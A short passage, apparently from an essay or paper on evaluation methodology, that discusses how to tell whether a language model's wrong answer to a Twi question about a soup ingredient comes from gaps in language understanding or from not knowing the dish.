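Even a well-controlled experiment would not fully meet the standard set by Borsboom and colleagues. The researcher can change the model's understanding of Twi only indirectly, through training text that may teach grammar, facts and habits of answering at once. Comparing several kinds of text helps narrow down the cause. The researcher can also ask the model to translate a Twi question into English and name the object in the photograph before it answers. If it gets both right and still chooses the wrong ingredient for the soup, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't know the dish.
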